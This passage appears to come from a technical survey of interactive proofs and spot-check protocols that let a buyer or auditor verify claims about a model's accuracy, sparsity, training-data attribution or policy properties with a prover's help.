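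If the outputs are written as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, any function is a sum of parities, each multiplied by its coefficient. A function is *t-sparse* if at most t of the coefficients are nonzero. The rule in the table is 4-sparse even if each case lists 100 facts. Small decision trees are sparse too.

A firm that knew the heavy sets could reconstruct a sparse f from its log, because 738 random examples are enough to estimate one coefficient to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. But 100 facts can form about 10³⁰ sets, far too many to try. The company could name the heavy sets for the firm. If it also names sets that are not heavy, this does no harm, because the firm will measure their coefficients as near zero. But if it leaves out every set that involves, for example, whether the customer lives abroad, the firm will not notice.

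The firm probably cannot find the missing sets by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that sparse functions are infeasible to learn from random examples alone if the *learning-parity-with-noise* assumption holds. This widely believed but unproven assumption is that no efficient algorithm can identify a parity from random examples when some of the labels are wrong.

The task is much easier with queries. If f is exactly a parity, flipping bit i changes the output exactly when i is in T, so n + 1 queries reveal T. If f agrees with the parity on only 55% of inputs, comparing two values of f is unreliable, because either may be wrong. In 1989, Goldreich and Levin published an algorithm that avoids this problem by guessing one of the two values instead of querying it.

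### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier runs this algorithm and the prover answers the queries. The verifier hides its own random examples among them. One round goes as follows:

1. **The secret direction.** The verifier takes m random labelled examples, where m is about log₂(40n/τ⁴). It secretly picks one of the n bits, i*, and flips that bit in all m inputs.
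2. **The random subspace.** It forms every combination of the flipped inputs, adding strings bit by bit without carrying. This gives 2ᵐ strings, which together make up a subspace H. It sends the prover a freshly chosen set of m strings that generates the same H.
3. **The answers.** For each string in H and each of the n bits, the prover reports the value of f at that string with that bit flipped.
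4. **The consistency check.** Flipping bit i* a second time restores the verifier's original inputs, so the prover has unknowingly labelled all of them. The verifier rejects if any of these labels is wrong.
5. **The majority vote.** The verifier guesses the values of a parity on the m generating strings, and tries all 2ᵐ guesses in turn. The parity of a sum is the sum of the parities, so each guess determines the parity everywhere in H. For each bit i, every string in H then casts a vote. If the guessed value at the string differs from the prover's answer at the string with bit i flipped, the vote is that i belongs to T. The majority decides for each bit, and the resulting set goes on a list, together with its complement to allow for negative coefficients.

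For a heavy set T, one of the guesses is right. Under that guess, a vote can be wrong only if f disagrees with the parity at one particular point. Since f agrees with a heavy parity on at least a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of inputs, and there are at least 40n/τ⁴ votes, the majority is very likely to be right for every bit. Wrong guesses add useless sets to the list, but the verifier later finds that their coefficients are small. With an honest prover, one round finds all the heavy sets with probability at least 1/2.

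A few false answers cannot overturn a majority of this size, so to hide a heavy set, the prover has to falsify more than a fraction τ/4 of its answers for at least one bit. The verifier picked that bit as i* with probability 1/n, and if it did, it catches the prover with probability at least τ/4. The chance of catching the prover in any one round may therefore be as low as τ/(4n).

The verifier must hide the direction i* because it can check only answers for that bit. Suppose the agent's rule is a parity over several facts, including bit 7, which records whether the customer lives abroad. To hide that the rule uses bit 7, the company can answer honestly for every other bit, but for bit 7 report the value of f at each string without flipping the bit. Flipping bit 7 then seems to make no difference, so the vote leaves it out and the true set never reaches the list. The company could lie this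 way without risk if it knew that i* was some other bit. But if there are 100 bits, each round has a 1 in 100 chance that i* is 7, in which case all the company's answers for that bit contradict the verifier's labels. Over 300 rounds, the company escapes detection only about 5% of the time.

Sending a fresh set of generating strings also hides which strings in H are the verifier's own flipped inputs. If the verifier sent those m inputs instead, the company could answer truthfully at them for every bit and lie everywhere else in H.

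The verifier runs about (4n/τ)·log(1/δ) rounds with fresh examples and combines the lists. A prover that cheats in nearly all of the rounds almost certainly fails a check. If it is honest in just a few, the heavy sets very probably appear in the lists from those rounds. The rounds can run in parallel, so the protocol needs only two messages. The verifier then estimates the coefficient of each listed set from random examples and sums the parities, weighted by these estimates.

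The resulting model outputs real numbers, so its loss is the mean squared error. This loss is within ε of that of the best t-sparse function, with no slack factor. The protocol is not proper because the model may have many more than t terms. The verifier uses only random examples, although the task is believed to be infeasible with such examples without a prover.

The protocol takes a polynomial but large amount of work. With 100 bits and τ = 0.1, m is 26, so the prover gives 6.7 billion answers in each round, and 95% confidence takes more than 10,000 rounds.

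The protocol works only if all inputs are equally likely and each has a fixed label. The coefficients are averages over all inputs with equal weight, and hiding the verifier's examples among the other questions also depends on uniformity. Flipping a bit of a uniformly random string gives another uniformly random string, so the examples look like all the other questions. With real customer data, most random strings might describe impossible customers, such as a first-time buyer with ten previous orders, so the few plausible strings on the list would probably be the verifier's examples.

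### Fewer examples and more classes

In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier needs more examples as n grows because it works out the members of each heavy set bit by bit. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, leave that work to the prover, which names the t heaviest sets, and the verifier only checks that none is missing. The number of random examples the verifier needs is polynomial in t and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error in the coefficients, and does not depend on n. The earlier protocol needed a number polynomial in both t and n.

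The verifier sorts all 2ⁿ parities into buckets without listing them. It draws s random strings and puts two parities in the same bucket if they agree on every string. Two different parities share a bucket with probability 2⁻ˢ, so 18 strings are enough to put 100 heavy sets into separate buckets with 95% confidence, whatever n is. The verifier then estimates the largest coefficient in each bucket and compares it with the coefficients of the sets that the prover named. If the prover left out a heavy set, the bucket containing that set has a large estimate that no named set accounts for.

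The estimate uses the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in a bucket, because the sum of squares would be 0.25 for both a hundred coefficients of 0.05 and a single coefficient of 0.5. With fourth powers, the hundred small coefficients give about 0.0006 and the large one gives 0.0625. The verifier can estimate this sum by averaging products of f's values at four related points.

Getting these values requires queries, but the verifier has only random examples. Each of the four points is uniformly random on its own, so the verifier can put one of its examples in a random position and construct the other queries around it. If the prover lies anywhere in a set of q queries, it lies about the hidden example with probability at least 1/q. The verifier sends 200·q·ln(1/δ) such sets, each with one hidden example. If the prover lies in at least q·ln(1/δ) sets, the verifier catches it with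 probability at least 1 − δ. If it lies in fewer, at most one set in 200 is affected, and a majority vote over the sets still gives the right result.

Gur and colleagues show that this conversion works for any protocol in which the prover sends a single proof, each query by itself looks like a random example, and the verifier can choose all its queries in advance so that they include a given input. They leave open whether it works when later queries depend on earlier answers.

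The same method applies to claims that a function depends on only k of its n inputs, such as the earlier claim that a policy uses three of its hundred inputs. The prover proposes a function of k inputs. The verifier estimates how often this function disagrees with f, and uses a property tester to estimate how close any function of k inputs can come to f. The verifier needs on the order of 2ᵏ · poly(k/ε) examples, again regardless of n, while the number of examples the honest prover's learning algorithm needs grows with log n.

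Gur and colleagues also treat functions computed by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates with fixed depth and polynomial size. Nobody knows how to learn this class from random examples, even if f belongs to it. With a prover, the verifier can learn it from somewhat more than polynomially many examples, but the slack factor grows as a power of log n. If that factor is 50, the guarantee is useless when the best function in the class has a loss of 0.02.

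In all these protocols, the honest prover is efficient. Gur and colleagues prove that without this requirement, on the order of 1/ε labelled examples are enough for any class and any input distribution, provided that each input has a fixed label. The prover searches the entire class for the best model, then proves that it searched correctly. The verifier's task is easy, but the search would be impossible for any real company. They therefore regard the verification model as trivial unless the honest prover's computation is limited.

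### Checking claims about training data

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) combines hidden test points with a different way of estimating the best possible loss. *Data attribution* estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its developer had trained it on different data. A developer might use it to pay the people who supplied training data according to their influence on the model. The developer gives each of the N data items a score, and the sum of the scores in any subset should predict how a model trained on that subset would behave.

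Finding good scores takes a lot of computation because each observation requires training a new model. Karchmer and colleagues cite *Datamodels* (2022), for which Ilyas and colleagues trained three million small image classifiers to find such scores. A supplier cannot repeat this, and the developer has a motive to cheat because halving every score would halve what it pays out.

The supplier can estimate the prediction error of the proposed scores with on the order of 1/ε² retrainings. But the supplier, like the buyer of a model, also needs to know the lowest error that any scores could achieve.

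The model's behaviour is a function of N bits, which record whether each item was in the training data. A sum of scores can capture the effect of each item separately but not the interactions between items, so its lowest possible error is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients over all sets of two or more items. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi et al., 2022) shows how to estimate this error without finding the best scores, using on the order of 1/ε³ retrainings, whatever N is.

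A verifier could do all of this alone, but a two-message protocol by Karchmer and colleagues reduces its work to the order of 1/ε² training runs. The verifier sends the developer about 1/ε³ random subsets of the data, with a random seed for each training run, and secretly marks about 1/ε² of them. The developer returns the trained models and its own scores. The verifier repeats the marked runs and rejects if any result differs. Otherwise, it uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible error and compares this with its own estimate of the scores' error.

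Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.1 the developer does 1,000 runs and the verifier repeats 100 of them. Karchmer and colleagues prove that the estimate remains accurate even if about 1/ε runs are false, which is 10 here, or 1%. If the developer falsifies more than that, by the detection formula 100 checks catch it with a probability of at least 63%, and 300 checks with at least 95%.

These repeated runs are spot checks, which the verifier computes after the answers arrive. The same arithmetic applies when an auditor recomputes part of an owner's audit results. The repeated runs require reproducible training, because an honest developer will fail the check if the same data and seed do not produce an equivalent model.

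The protocol also reduces only the number of retrainings the verifier must do, and each one still takes longer as the dataset grows. It requires less computation for claims about which internal components of a model are responsible for an output, because each observation requires only running the model once with some of its components set to a constant.

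## Proofs that a model is close to having a property

A verifier can use hidden test points to check that most of a prover's answers are right. Some claims are about all of a policy's answers together, such as the claim that it never gives two inputs the same output. Such a claim is a property in the sense of property testing, and a verifier can test it with much less work if a prover helps.

The policy can be viewed as a table that lists the action it takes in each possible situation. If a situation consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, the table has n = 2⁴⁰ entries, about a trillion. The verifier can look up any entry by running the policy, but it cannot read them all. Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld first considered proofs for such a verifier. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013) developed the general theory in *Interactive proofs of proximity*. Their definition adds a prover to the property tester.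 The verifier must accept a function that has the property if the prover is honest, and reject a function that is ε-far from the property whatever the prover does, each with probability at least two thirds.

The verifier can only check that the table is close to having the property, because a single entry can decide whether the table has it exactly, and the verifier will probably not read that entry.

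If message length did not matter, every property would be easy to verify. The prover could send a complete table g, and the verifier could check without any queries that g has the property, then compare g with the policy on 3/ε random entries. A policy that is ε-far from the property differs from g on more than a fraction ε of the entries, so the verifier would find a difference with at least 95% probability. For ε = 0.01 this takes 300 queries, but the message has a trillion entries. The theory is therefore about keeping both the queries and the communication far below n.

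### One claim, tested alone and with a prover

Suppose a seller offers a firm a policy that assigns a billion account numbers to a billion storage locations, and claims that no two accounts share a location. A policy with this property is a *permutation*. If the policy is 0.05-far from a permutation, more than 5% of its assignments would have to change to make it one. More than 50 million locations must then be empty, because each empty location can be filled by moving one account out of a shared location.

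Without help, the firm can only look up random accounts until it finds two that share a location. If 50 million locations hold two accounts each, it needs about 245,000 look-ups to find a pair with 95% confidence. *Location-Invariant Properties of Functions versus Properties of Distributions* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) gives the general number of queries as on the order of √(n/ε), and every tester needs at least on the order of √n.

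The firm picks a location at random and asks the seller which account is stored there. It looks up that account and rejects if the policy sends it somewhere else. No answer can pass if the location is empty, so each round has at least a 5% chance of exposing a false claim. Sixty rounds, with one look-up each, give 95% confidence, and the firm would need the same number of rounds for a trillion accounts.

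The seller can't replace this exchange with a certificate written in advance. *An Exponential Separation Between MA and AM Proofs of Proximity* (Gur, Liu and Rothblum, 2018) proves that for ε up to 0.1, the certificate's length multiplied by the number of queries must be at least on the order of √n. In the exchange, the seller's answers are short because it only has to account for the locations the firm picked.

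To find the account at a given location, the seller may have to run the policy on nearly all of the billion accounts. Goldreich and Rothblum reduce this work with spot checks. For example, the firm can send 1.5 million random accounts, and the seller returns their locations. The firm rejects if any two locations match, and then looks up 40,000 of the accounts itself. In the policy with 50 million shared locations, the 1.5 million accounts contain about 110 pairs that share a location. To avoid rejection, the seller has to falsify at least one answer in each pair, and the firm catches at least one false answer with about 95% probability. The firm makes more queries than the 60 above but far fewer than 245,000, and the seller makes 1.5 million instead of a billion.

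The same approach works for every property that depends only on how often each output occurs. If there are k possible outputs, the prover looks up on the order of k/ε² random entries and the verifier spot-checks about 1/ε of them. For a policy with ten actions and ε = 0.05, the prover looks up 4,000 entries and the verifier checks 20, ignoring constants. If the claim concerns a single average, such as the share of situations in which the policy takes one action, the prover's work, like the verifier's, does not grow with k.

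### Every property that parallel computers can check quickly

The main theorem of Rothblum and colleagues covers properties in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in a time that grows only as a power of log n. Examples are counting, sorting and comparing all pairs of entries. The restriction applies to the computation that checks the table, so the policy's own network can have any number of layers.

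Every such property has a proof of proximity that uses roughly √n queries and √n bits of communication. For a trillion entries, that is about a million queries and a million bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. There is no comparable result for testing without a prover, and for many natural properties a tester needs a number of queries proportional to n.

The proof turns every claim of this kind into the claim that the table satisfies a system of linear equations. A simple way to check such a system is to arrange the table as a square grid, with √n rows of √n entries. For each equation, the prover reports how much each row contributes to the total. The verifier rejects if the contributions don't add up, or if no row could make the contributions reported for it. It then reads a few random rows and compares them with the report. If the table is ε-far from satisfying the equations,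 more than a fraction ε of the rows don't match the report, because otherwise changing only those rows, at most a fraction ε of the table, would make it satisfy the equations. Reading 3/ε random rows is therefore enough to find a mismatch with 95% probability.

Rothblum and colleagues use more rounds to further reduce the number of queries and bits. With two rounds, their protocol needs about n^(3/4) of each, which is a billion for the trillion-entry table. To reach √n, it needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of log n. They also prove that for some properties in NC, any two-round protocol must use at least about √n queries and bits in total.

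The verifier can make fewer queries if it exchanges more bits with the prover. In Rothblum and Rothblum's 2020 version, it chooses a number τ, makes about τ + 1/ε queries and exchanges about n/τ bits. If it made ten thousand queries to the trillion-entry table, it would exchange about a hundred million bits. Under a strong cryptographic assumption, Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2015 that for some properties the number of queries multiplied by the number of bits exchanged cannot be much smaller than n.

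In these protocols, the honest prover reads the whole table and does work polynomial in n. If the policy's input consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, that means at least a trillion runs of the policy, which is conceivable for a small model. With 100 facts, the table has about 10³⁰ entries, and even the verifier would need about 10¹⁵ queries. In practice, the theorem therefore applies only to policies with a limited number of situations, or to a limited part of a larger policy's inputs.

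### When nobody knows the distribution

So far, all n situations have counted equally. But most combinations in the table may never occur, so a policy could follow a rule in nearly every entry and still break it for half the actual customers. In *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*, Aaronson, Gur and colleagues (2023) therefore measure distance under an unknown distribution D. The verifier can still query any entry, and it can also draw random situations from D. The prover sees the whole table but not the verifier's queries or samples.

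Their main theorem again covers every property in NC. For any τ up to √n, the verifier makes about τ + 1/ε queries, draws about as many samples, and exchanges about n/τ + 1/ε bits, up to logarithmic factors. When ε is at least τ/n, this matches the best known general protocols for the case where all situations are weighted equally. With a trillion entries and τ set to a million, the protocol is less efficient than those only when ε is below one in a million. Without a prover, distribution-free testers exist only for a few properties with special structure.

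The theorem extends to some properties that take larger circuits to check. For very small ε, Aaronson and colleagues also give protocols that need less communication if D is reasonably smooth, or if the parts of a situation are independent under D.

The protocol above can fail when D is unknown. Suppose that in the storage policy, only accounts 17 and 18 share a location, and each receives a quarter of the firm's traffic. The policy is then 0.25-far from a permutation under D, but the protocol would almost certainly miss the shared location, because only one location in a billion is empty.

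Goldreich and Rothblum describe another protocol for permutations, in which the firm picks an account at random, looks up its location, and sends the seller only the location. The seller must name the account. In their version all accounts are equally likely, but the protocol also works if the firm draws the account from D. When the seller receives the shared location, it cannot know whether the firm drew 17 or 18, so it names the wrong one half the time. Each round therefore fails with probability 0.25, which equals the distance.

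The same holds for any policy and any D. The smallest change that makes the policy a permutation keeps the most frequent account at each location and moves the others to empty locations. The seller's best strategy is to name the most frequent account at the location, so the seller fails whenever the firm has drawn one of the others. If the policy is ε-far from a permutation, 3/ε rounds are enough to detect this with 95% confidence, and the firm does not need to learn D.

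Aaronson and colleagues also have more efficient protocols for properties with *self-correction*, such as being a parity, where the correct value of any entry can be computed from a few random entries. Suppose the policy agrees with a parity on 99% of all inputs. To find the parity's value at x, the verifier picks a random string r, adds x to it bit by bit without carrying, and checks whether the policy gives different outputs for r and for the sum. This gives the correct value at least 98% of the time, even if the policy is wrong at x. The verifier can then compare the policy with the corrected values on inputs drawn from D.

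"Distribution-free" means that the protocol works for whatever distribution the verifier samples from, but the conclusion applies only to that distribution. If the seller's customers change afterward, the firm has to repeat the test.

Some verifiers can't query the function they are checking, for example when the function gives the correct diagnosis for each patient. *Sample-Based Proofs of Proximity* shows how a verifier that sees only random entries of the function can, with a prover's help, simulate a protocol that uses queries. One round and a constant number of samples are enough for every property with a suitable tester.

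### Claims about the distribution itself

Some claims are about which situations occur, not how the policy responds to them. For example, a company might say that its agent has handled at least 500,000 of a million possible kinds of case. The verifier can draw cases at random but cannot look up how likely a given kind is.

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) gave the first protocols for proving that a distribution is close to having a property. The prover describes the whole distribution, and the verifier checks the description with an identity test, as in PAC verification. If there are N kinds of case, this takes on the order of √N samples for any property. But a tester without a prover can check that all kinds are equally likely with on the order of √N samples, and no prover can reduce that number.

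Goldreich and Rothblum attribute the difference between functions and distributions to what the verifier can check. If a seller claims that account 17 goes to location 5, the verifier can check this with one query, but a single random sample cannot confirm a claim about probabilities.

A prover helps much more with other claims. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), Herman and Rothblum found two-message protocols in 2022 for the number of kinds that occur, for entropy (a measure of how evenly the cases spread over the kinds) and for the distance from uniform. With N possible kinds, a verifier needs on the order of N/log N samples to test these alone, but only about √N with a prover. For a million kinds, that is roughly 72,000 samples against 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The table shows how the verifier's queries or samples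 grow for a fixed ε.

| Claim | Access | Alone | With a prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function never repeats an output | queries | √n | does not grow with n |
| All N kinds are equally likely | samples | √N | √N |
| All kinds that occur are equally likely | samples | N^(2/3) | √N |
| At least a given number of kinds occur | samples | N/log N | √N |

The honest prover in these protocols must learn nearly the whole distribution, which takes about N samples. In *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, Herman and Rothblum (2025) show that this is unavoidable for several natural claims. For example, to verify that all kinds that occur are equally likely, either the verifier must draw on the order of N^(2/3) samples, as many as it would need without a prover, or the honest prover must draw on the order of N.

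They argue that the verifier could have made up any message from a prover with few samples. Suppose a protocol for 2N kinds exists in which the honest prover draws at most N/2 samples and just passes them on. A tester without a prover wants to know whether an unknown distribution over N kinds is uniform over half of them. It mixes this distribution in equal parts with a uniform distribution over N/2 additional kinds, and gives all the kinds random new names. It then writes the prover's message itself, using only the kinds it added.

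If the unknown distribution is uniform over half of its kinds, all the kinds in the mixture are equally likely. Their names are random, so the verifier cannot tell that the message leaves out half of them, and it accepts. If the unknown distribution is far from uniform over any half, a cheating prover could have sent the same message, so the verifier rejects. The tester therefore gets the right answer using only the samples that the verifier needs. Since testing alone takes on the order of N^(2/3) samples, the verifier needs that many too.

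The result also covers protocols that are sound only against provers with realistic computing power, such as those in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024). It doesn't cover every property, since *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) constructs some for which both parties can save samples. Couteau and colleagues respond to the result by measuring the work of drawing cases separately from the work of running and scoring a model on them, because a prover can still reduce the latter.

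Even with a prover that knows everything, a verifier needs about √N samples for most of these claims. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that can also request samples from a chosen subset of the kinds. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) instead has the verifier check that distributions are far apart. A simple test suggests why this can take few samples. The verifier flips a coin to choose one of two distributions, draws a case from it, and asks the prover which distribution the case came from. If the distributions are identical, the prover is right half the time, and if they have no kinds in common, it is always right. The number of rounds needed to distinguish these two situations does not depend on N.

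### What "close" leaves open

Suppose the firm accepts a proof of proximity, with ε = 0.001, for the property that its counterpart's agent never withdraws an accepted offer. Apart from a small chance that the verdict is wrong, this means that some policy that always follows the rule agrees with the agent in at least 99.9% of situations. The two can differ in any of the remaining situations, of which there can be up to a billion in a table of a trillion entries.

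The exceptions could again depend on a reference number that the other company controls. An agent that withdraws accepted offers exactly when the number ends in 417 is 0.1%-close to the rule if all numbers are equally likely. A firm with 10,000 negotiations a day would then lose about ten offers. The proof remains correct even if the other company makes every number end in 417. When the distribution D is unknown, the exceptions can also include any number of situations that D never produces.

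The exceptional fraction counts the entries that would have to change, which may be far fewer than the entries involved in a violation. Suppose there are 1,000 possible prices, and the claim is that an agent accepts every offer at or above some price and refuses the rest. An agent that accepts only the lowest price is 0.1%-close to this rule, because changing that one decision gives a policy that refuses everything. Yet this agent refuses 999 prices that are better than the one it accepts.

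Separate proofs can be combined if each rule applies to one situation at a time. A policy that is 0.1%-close to each of two such rules, under the same distribution, breaks at least one of them in at most 0.2% of situations. The same reasoning fails for properties of the whole table. Every table is within one entry of having an even number of acceptances and within one entry of having an odd number, but no table has both properties.

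A smaller ε allows fewer exceptions but requires more queries. Aaronson and colleagues note that any proof of proximity for a nontrivial property needs on the order of 1/ε queries. If the policy breaks the rule in only a few entries and the verifier reads none of them, a prover can act as if the policy never broke the rule. In the trillion-entry table, a million queries can reduce ε to about three in a million, which still allows three million exceptions. Ruling out even a single exception this way would take about as many queries as the table has entries.

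## Auditing a fixed model with its owner's help

The buyer of a diagnostic model wants to know how often it is right, and the firm facing a negotiating agent wants to know how often the agent withdraws an accepted offer. Both want to know one rate of a finished model, not whether a better model exists. A verifier can estimate such a rate alone, but this takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, where g is the tolerance gap and an evaluation means running the model on one input and scoring the answer. Couteau and colleagues show how a verifier can leave most of these evaluations to the model's owner, who gains most from a favourable result and usually has more resources.

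### Spot checks

The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier draws on the order of 1/g² random inputs from the distribution D and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner evaluates the model on all of them and returns a mark for each.
3. The verifier averages the marks and rejects if the average is too far from the claimed rate.
4. The verifier picks on the order of 1/g of the inputs at random, evaluates the model on them itself, and rejects if any of its marks differs from the owner's.

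Suppose the seller of the diagnostic model claims that it diagnoses 80% of patients correctly. The buyer must accept if the true accuracy is within 0.01 of the claim and reject if it differs by more than 0.03, so g is 0.02. For each evaluation, a specialist has to determine the patient's true condition.

The buyer sends 73,778 patient records. By Hoeffding's inequality, the model's accuracy on this many records is within 0.005 of its true accuracy with 95% probability. She rejects if the average of the seller's marks is more than 0.015 away from 0.80. This margin allows the claim to be off by 0.01 and the sample by another 0.005, so an honest seller with a true claim passes unless the sample is off by more than 0.005.

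Now suppose the true accuracy is below 77%. Unless the sample is unlucky, the model is right on less than 77.5% of the records. The seller has to report at least 78.5% to pass, so it must mark at least 1% of the records, or 738, falsely. Each record the buyer checks at random has at least a 1% chance of being one of these, so the chance that 299 checks miss them all is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An unlucky sample adds at most another 5%, so a false claim passes at most 10% of the time.

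Without the seller, the buyer would need 18,445 evaluations to estimate the accuracy to within half the gap. With the seller's help, she needs 299. The seller does four times as much work as the buyer would have done alone, because the sample must be accurate to within a quarter of the gap to leave room for catching lies. Halving the gap to 0.01 raises the seller's work to about 295,000 evaluations but the buyer's only to 598.

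The buyer must choose the 299 records after the marks arrive, because a seller who knew her choice in advance could mark those records honestly and falsify the others. She can choose them at random in front of the seller, and she needs no diagnoses until then. A verifier who uses hidden test points, by contrast, needs to know some answers beforehand and disguise them among the other questions. The buyer does have to control how the sample is drawn, since a seller who selected the records could choose easy patients and report every mark truthfully.

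### Sending fewer marks

The spot-check protocol requires the owner to send a mark for every input. A protocol in which the owner sends less grew out of *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025), which studies proofs where the honest prover, like the verifier, reads only a small part of the table. In Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson's 2013 protocol for checking a rate, the honest prover had to read at least the whole table.

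The buyer can check a total by having the seller split it. Suppose the seller states that the model is right on 58,000 of the 73,778 records. The seller then divides the list into halves and states a total for each. The buyer checks that the two totals add up to 58,000 and picks one half at random. The seller splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process until, after about 17 splits, a single record remains, which the buyer evaluates herself.

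If the seller has overstated the total by 1% of the sample, the average overstatement per record is 1%. The totals for the two halves must add up to the stated total, so the seller can move the overstatement from one half to the other but cannot remove it. Averaged over the buyer's random choices, it stays at 1% per record at every level. At a single record the seller's mark is either right or wrong, so it must be wrong with a probability of at least 1%. One descent is therefore as likely to catch the overstatement as one spot check, and 299 of them again give 95% confidence. The order matters, as it does with spot checks, so the seller has to state both totals before it learns which half the buyer will follow.

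Amir and colleagues applied this kind of splitting to the whole table. Their honest prover cannot read whole sections of the table, so it estimates each section's total by sampling. It samples again in each of about 1/g repetitions, so its work grows as 1/g³. They left open whether the work could grow as 1/g² instead. Couteau and colleagues achieved this by drawing the sample first and splitting only the sample. The prover knows all the totals exactly because it has evaluated every input in the sample.

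The table gives the resources used when an honest owner's claim is exact, so g is the error at which the verifier must reject. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including those that depend on the size of the policy's table.

| Protocol | Verifier's evaluations | Owner's evaluations | Bits exchanged | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | 1/g | 1/g² | 1/g² | 1 |
| Amir and colleagues | 1/g | 1/g³ | 1/g | log of the table's size |
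| Couteau and colleagues, many rounds | 1/g | 1/g² | 1/g | log(1/g) |
| Couteau and colleagues, one round | 1/g^(4/3) | 1/g² | 1/g^(4/3) | 1 |

The logarithmic factors limit the saving at moderate gaps. For g = 0.02, the seller's totals in 299 descents take about 41,000 bits, compared with 73,778 bits for a full list of marks. For g = 0.002, they take about 0.8 million bits instead of 7.4 million. These savings matter little to the buyer of the diagnostic model, who has to send the seller tens of thousands of patient records anyway.

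Amir and colleagues also treat properties that a program with a fixed amount of memory can check in one pass over the table, such as the rule that an agent refuses every offer below some price and accepts every offer from that price upwards. Here too the verifier needs only on the order of 1/ε queries to reject policies that are ε-far from the property. Rates needed a separate protocol because checking them requires counting, and a running total takes up more memory as the table gets longer.

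### What the owner's help cannot save

Couteau and colleagues prove that the verifier needs on the order of 1/g evaluations no matter what the owner does. The reason is the same as for proofs of proximity. A barely acceptable claim becomes false if slightly more than a fraction g of the answers change, and the owner can hide this unless the verifier checks one of the changed answers.

They also prove that the owner and the verifier together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations. If fewer were enough, a verifier working alone could play both its own part and the honest owner's, and so test the model with fewer evaluations than any test requires. The protocol therefore moves evaluations from the verifier to the owner without reducing the total.

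An honest owner must also run a small risk of failing, unless the owner and the verifier together read a fixed share of the whole table. Suppose the claim is that a policy outputs yes in exactly half of all situations. The verifier must reject a policy that never outputs yes at least some of the time. If the verifier and the honest owner have read only a few entries when this happens, there is another policy that outputs no in all of those entries and yes in exactly half of all situations. The same run would reject that policy too, although the claim about it is true.

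### Real cases and generated cases

To evaluate a model, someone has to obtain an input, run the model on it and score the result. Couteau and colleagues count the work of obtaining inputs separately from the work of running and scoring, and the work of obtaining them depends on where they come from.

If the inputs come from a real population, such as a hospital's patients, the verifier has to wait for random cases to arrive, which the paper calls *black-box sampling*. The buyer evaluates the model on only 299 records but has to collect all 73,778 herself, and any protocol requires the verifier to collect on the order of 1/g² records. The proof works like Mutreja and Shafer's. Suppose the claim is acceptable for one population but not for another whose true rate differs by 2g. A dishonest owner can behave the same way with both, so the verifier has to tell the two rates apart from its own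 samples, which takes on the order of 1/g² samples.

Goldreich and Rothblum showed that a prover can reduce the number of samples needed to verify some other claims about distributions, but a prover cannot do this for an ordinary rate. *Verification of Statistical Properties* raises a practical difficulty with using such protocols to sell a dataset. Each prospective customer needs a considerable amount of data from the dataset, so a seller who supplies it gives away large parts of the product to one customer after another.

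The lower bound applies to rates that are not close to 0 or 1. To check a claim that something never happens, a verifier working alone needs only about 3/g cases. Even with the owner's help it needs on the order of 1/g evaluations, so the help makes little difference. The firm that wants to confirm that the agent never withdraws an accepted offer can test the agent without the owner's help.

Suppose instead that a public program, the generator, produces the inputs. It turns a string of 128 random bits, called a seed, into a simulated negotiation, and anyone who uses the same seed gets the same negotiation. The paper calls this *gray-box sampling*. The seeds play the role of the entries in a table, and the rate over all seeds is the rate under the generator's distribution. The generator, the model and the scoring rule must be fixed before the verifier chooses any seeds.

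The verifier can describe the whole sample in two random numbers, from which the owner computes a list of seeds by a fixed formula. Any two seeds on the list are independent, but the list as a whole is not, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. With Chebyshev's inequality, which is weaker, the same accuracy and confidence require 200,000 seeds instead of 73,778. The owner does the extra work. The verifier sends a few hundred bits and generates only the negotiations it checks, on the order of 1/g of them. Splitting totals is worthwhile here because a full list of marks would be by far the longest message. An owner can also evaluate one public set of generated cases for many verifiers, which the next section covers.

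### When the two sides score differently

In the spot-check protocol, a single differing mark leads to rejection, which assumes that both sides would always give the same answer the same mark. If the buyer's and seller's specialists disagree in good faith about 0.5% of patients, there is a 78% chance that 299 checks include at least one such patient, so an honest seller would usually fail.

Couteau and colleagues describe disagreement with two numbers. On a share ρ of the inputs, the two sides' scores may differ in any way at all. On all the others, they differ by at most γ, with scores running from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no marks γ can be 0, and ρ is then the share of inputs on which the judges disagree. The average disagreement is at most

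κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

When the verifier's judges score the answers, a true claim can look worse by κ and a false claim better by κ. This leaves a gap of η = g − 2κ, and the protocol works only if η is greater than zero.

With a gap of 0.02 and 0.5% disagreement, η is 0.01. The buyer now counts mismatches instead of rejecting at the first one. An honest seller's marks should differ from the buyer's in about 0.5% of checks, while a false claim leads to mismatches in nearly 1.5% or more. The buyer accepts if the mismatch rate is at most half the gap, or 1%. When scores are not just yes or no, a difference of, say, 0.3 between the seller's and buyer's scores counts as a mismatch with probability 0.3.

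The owner's work grows as 1/η² and the verifier's as g/η². With the constants in the paper's proof, the buyer needs about 26,000 checks for 95% confidence. Those constants are loose, but a tighter calculation would still give thousands of checks rather than 299. Working alone, she would need about 74,000 evaluations to measure the rate to within half of η by her own specialists' standard.

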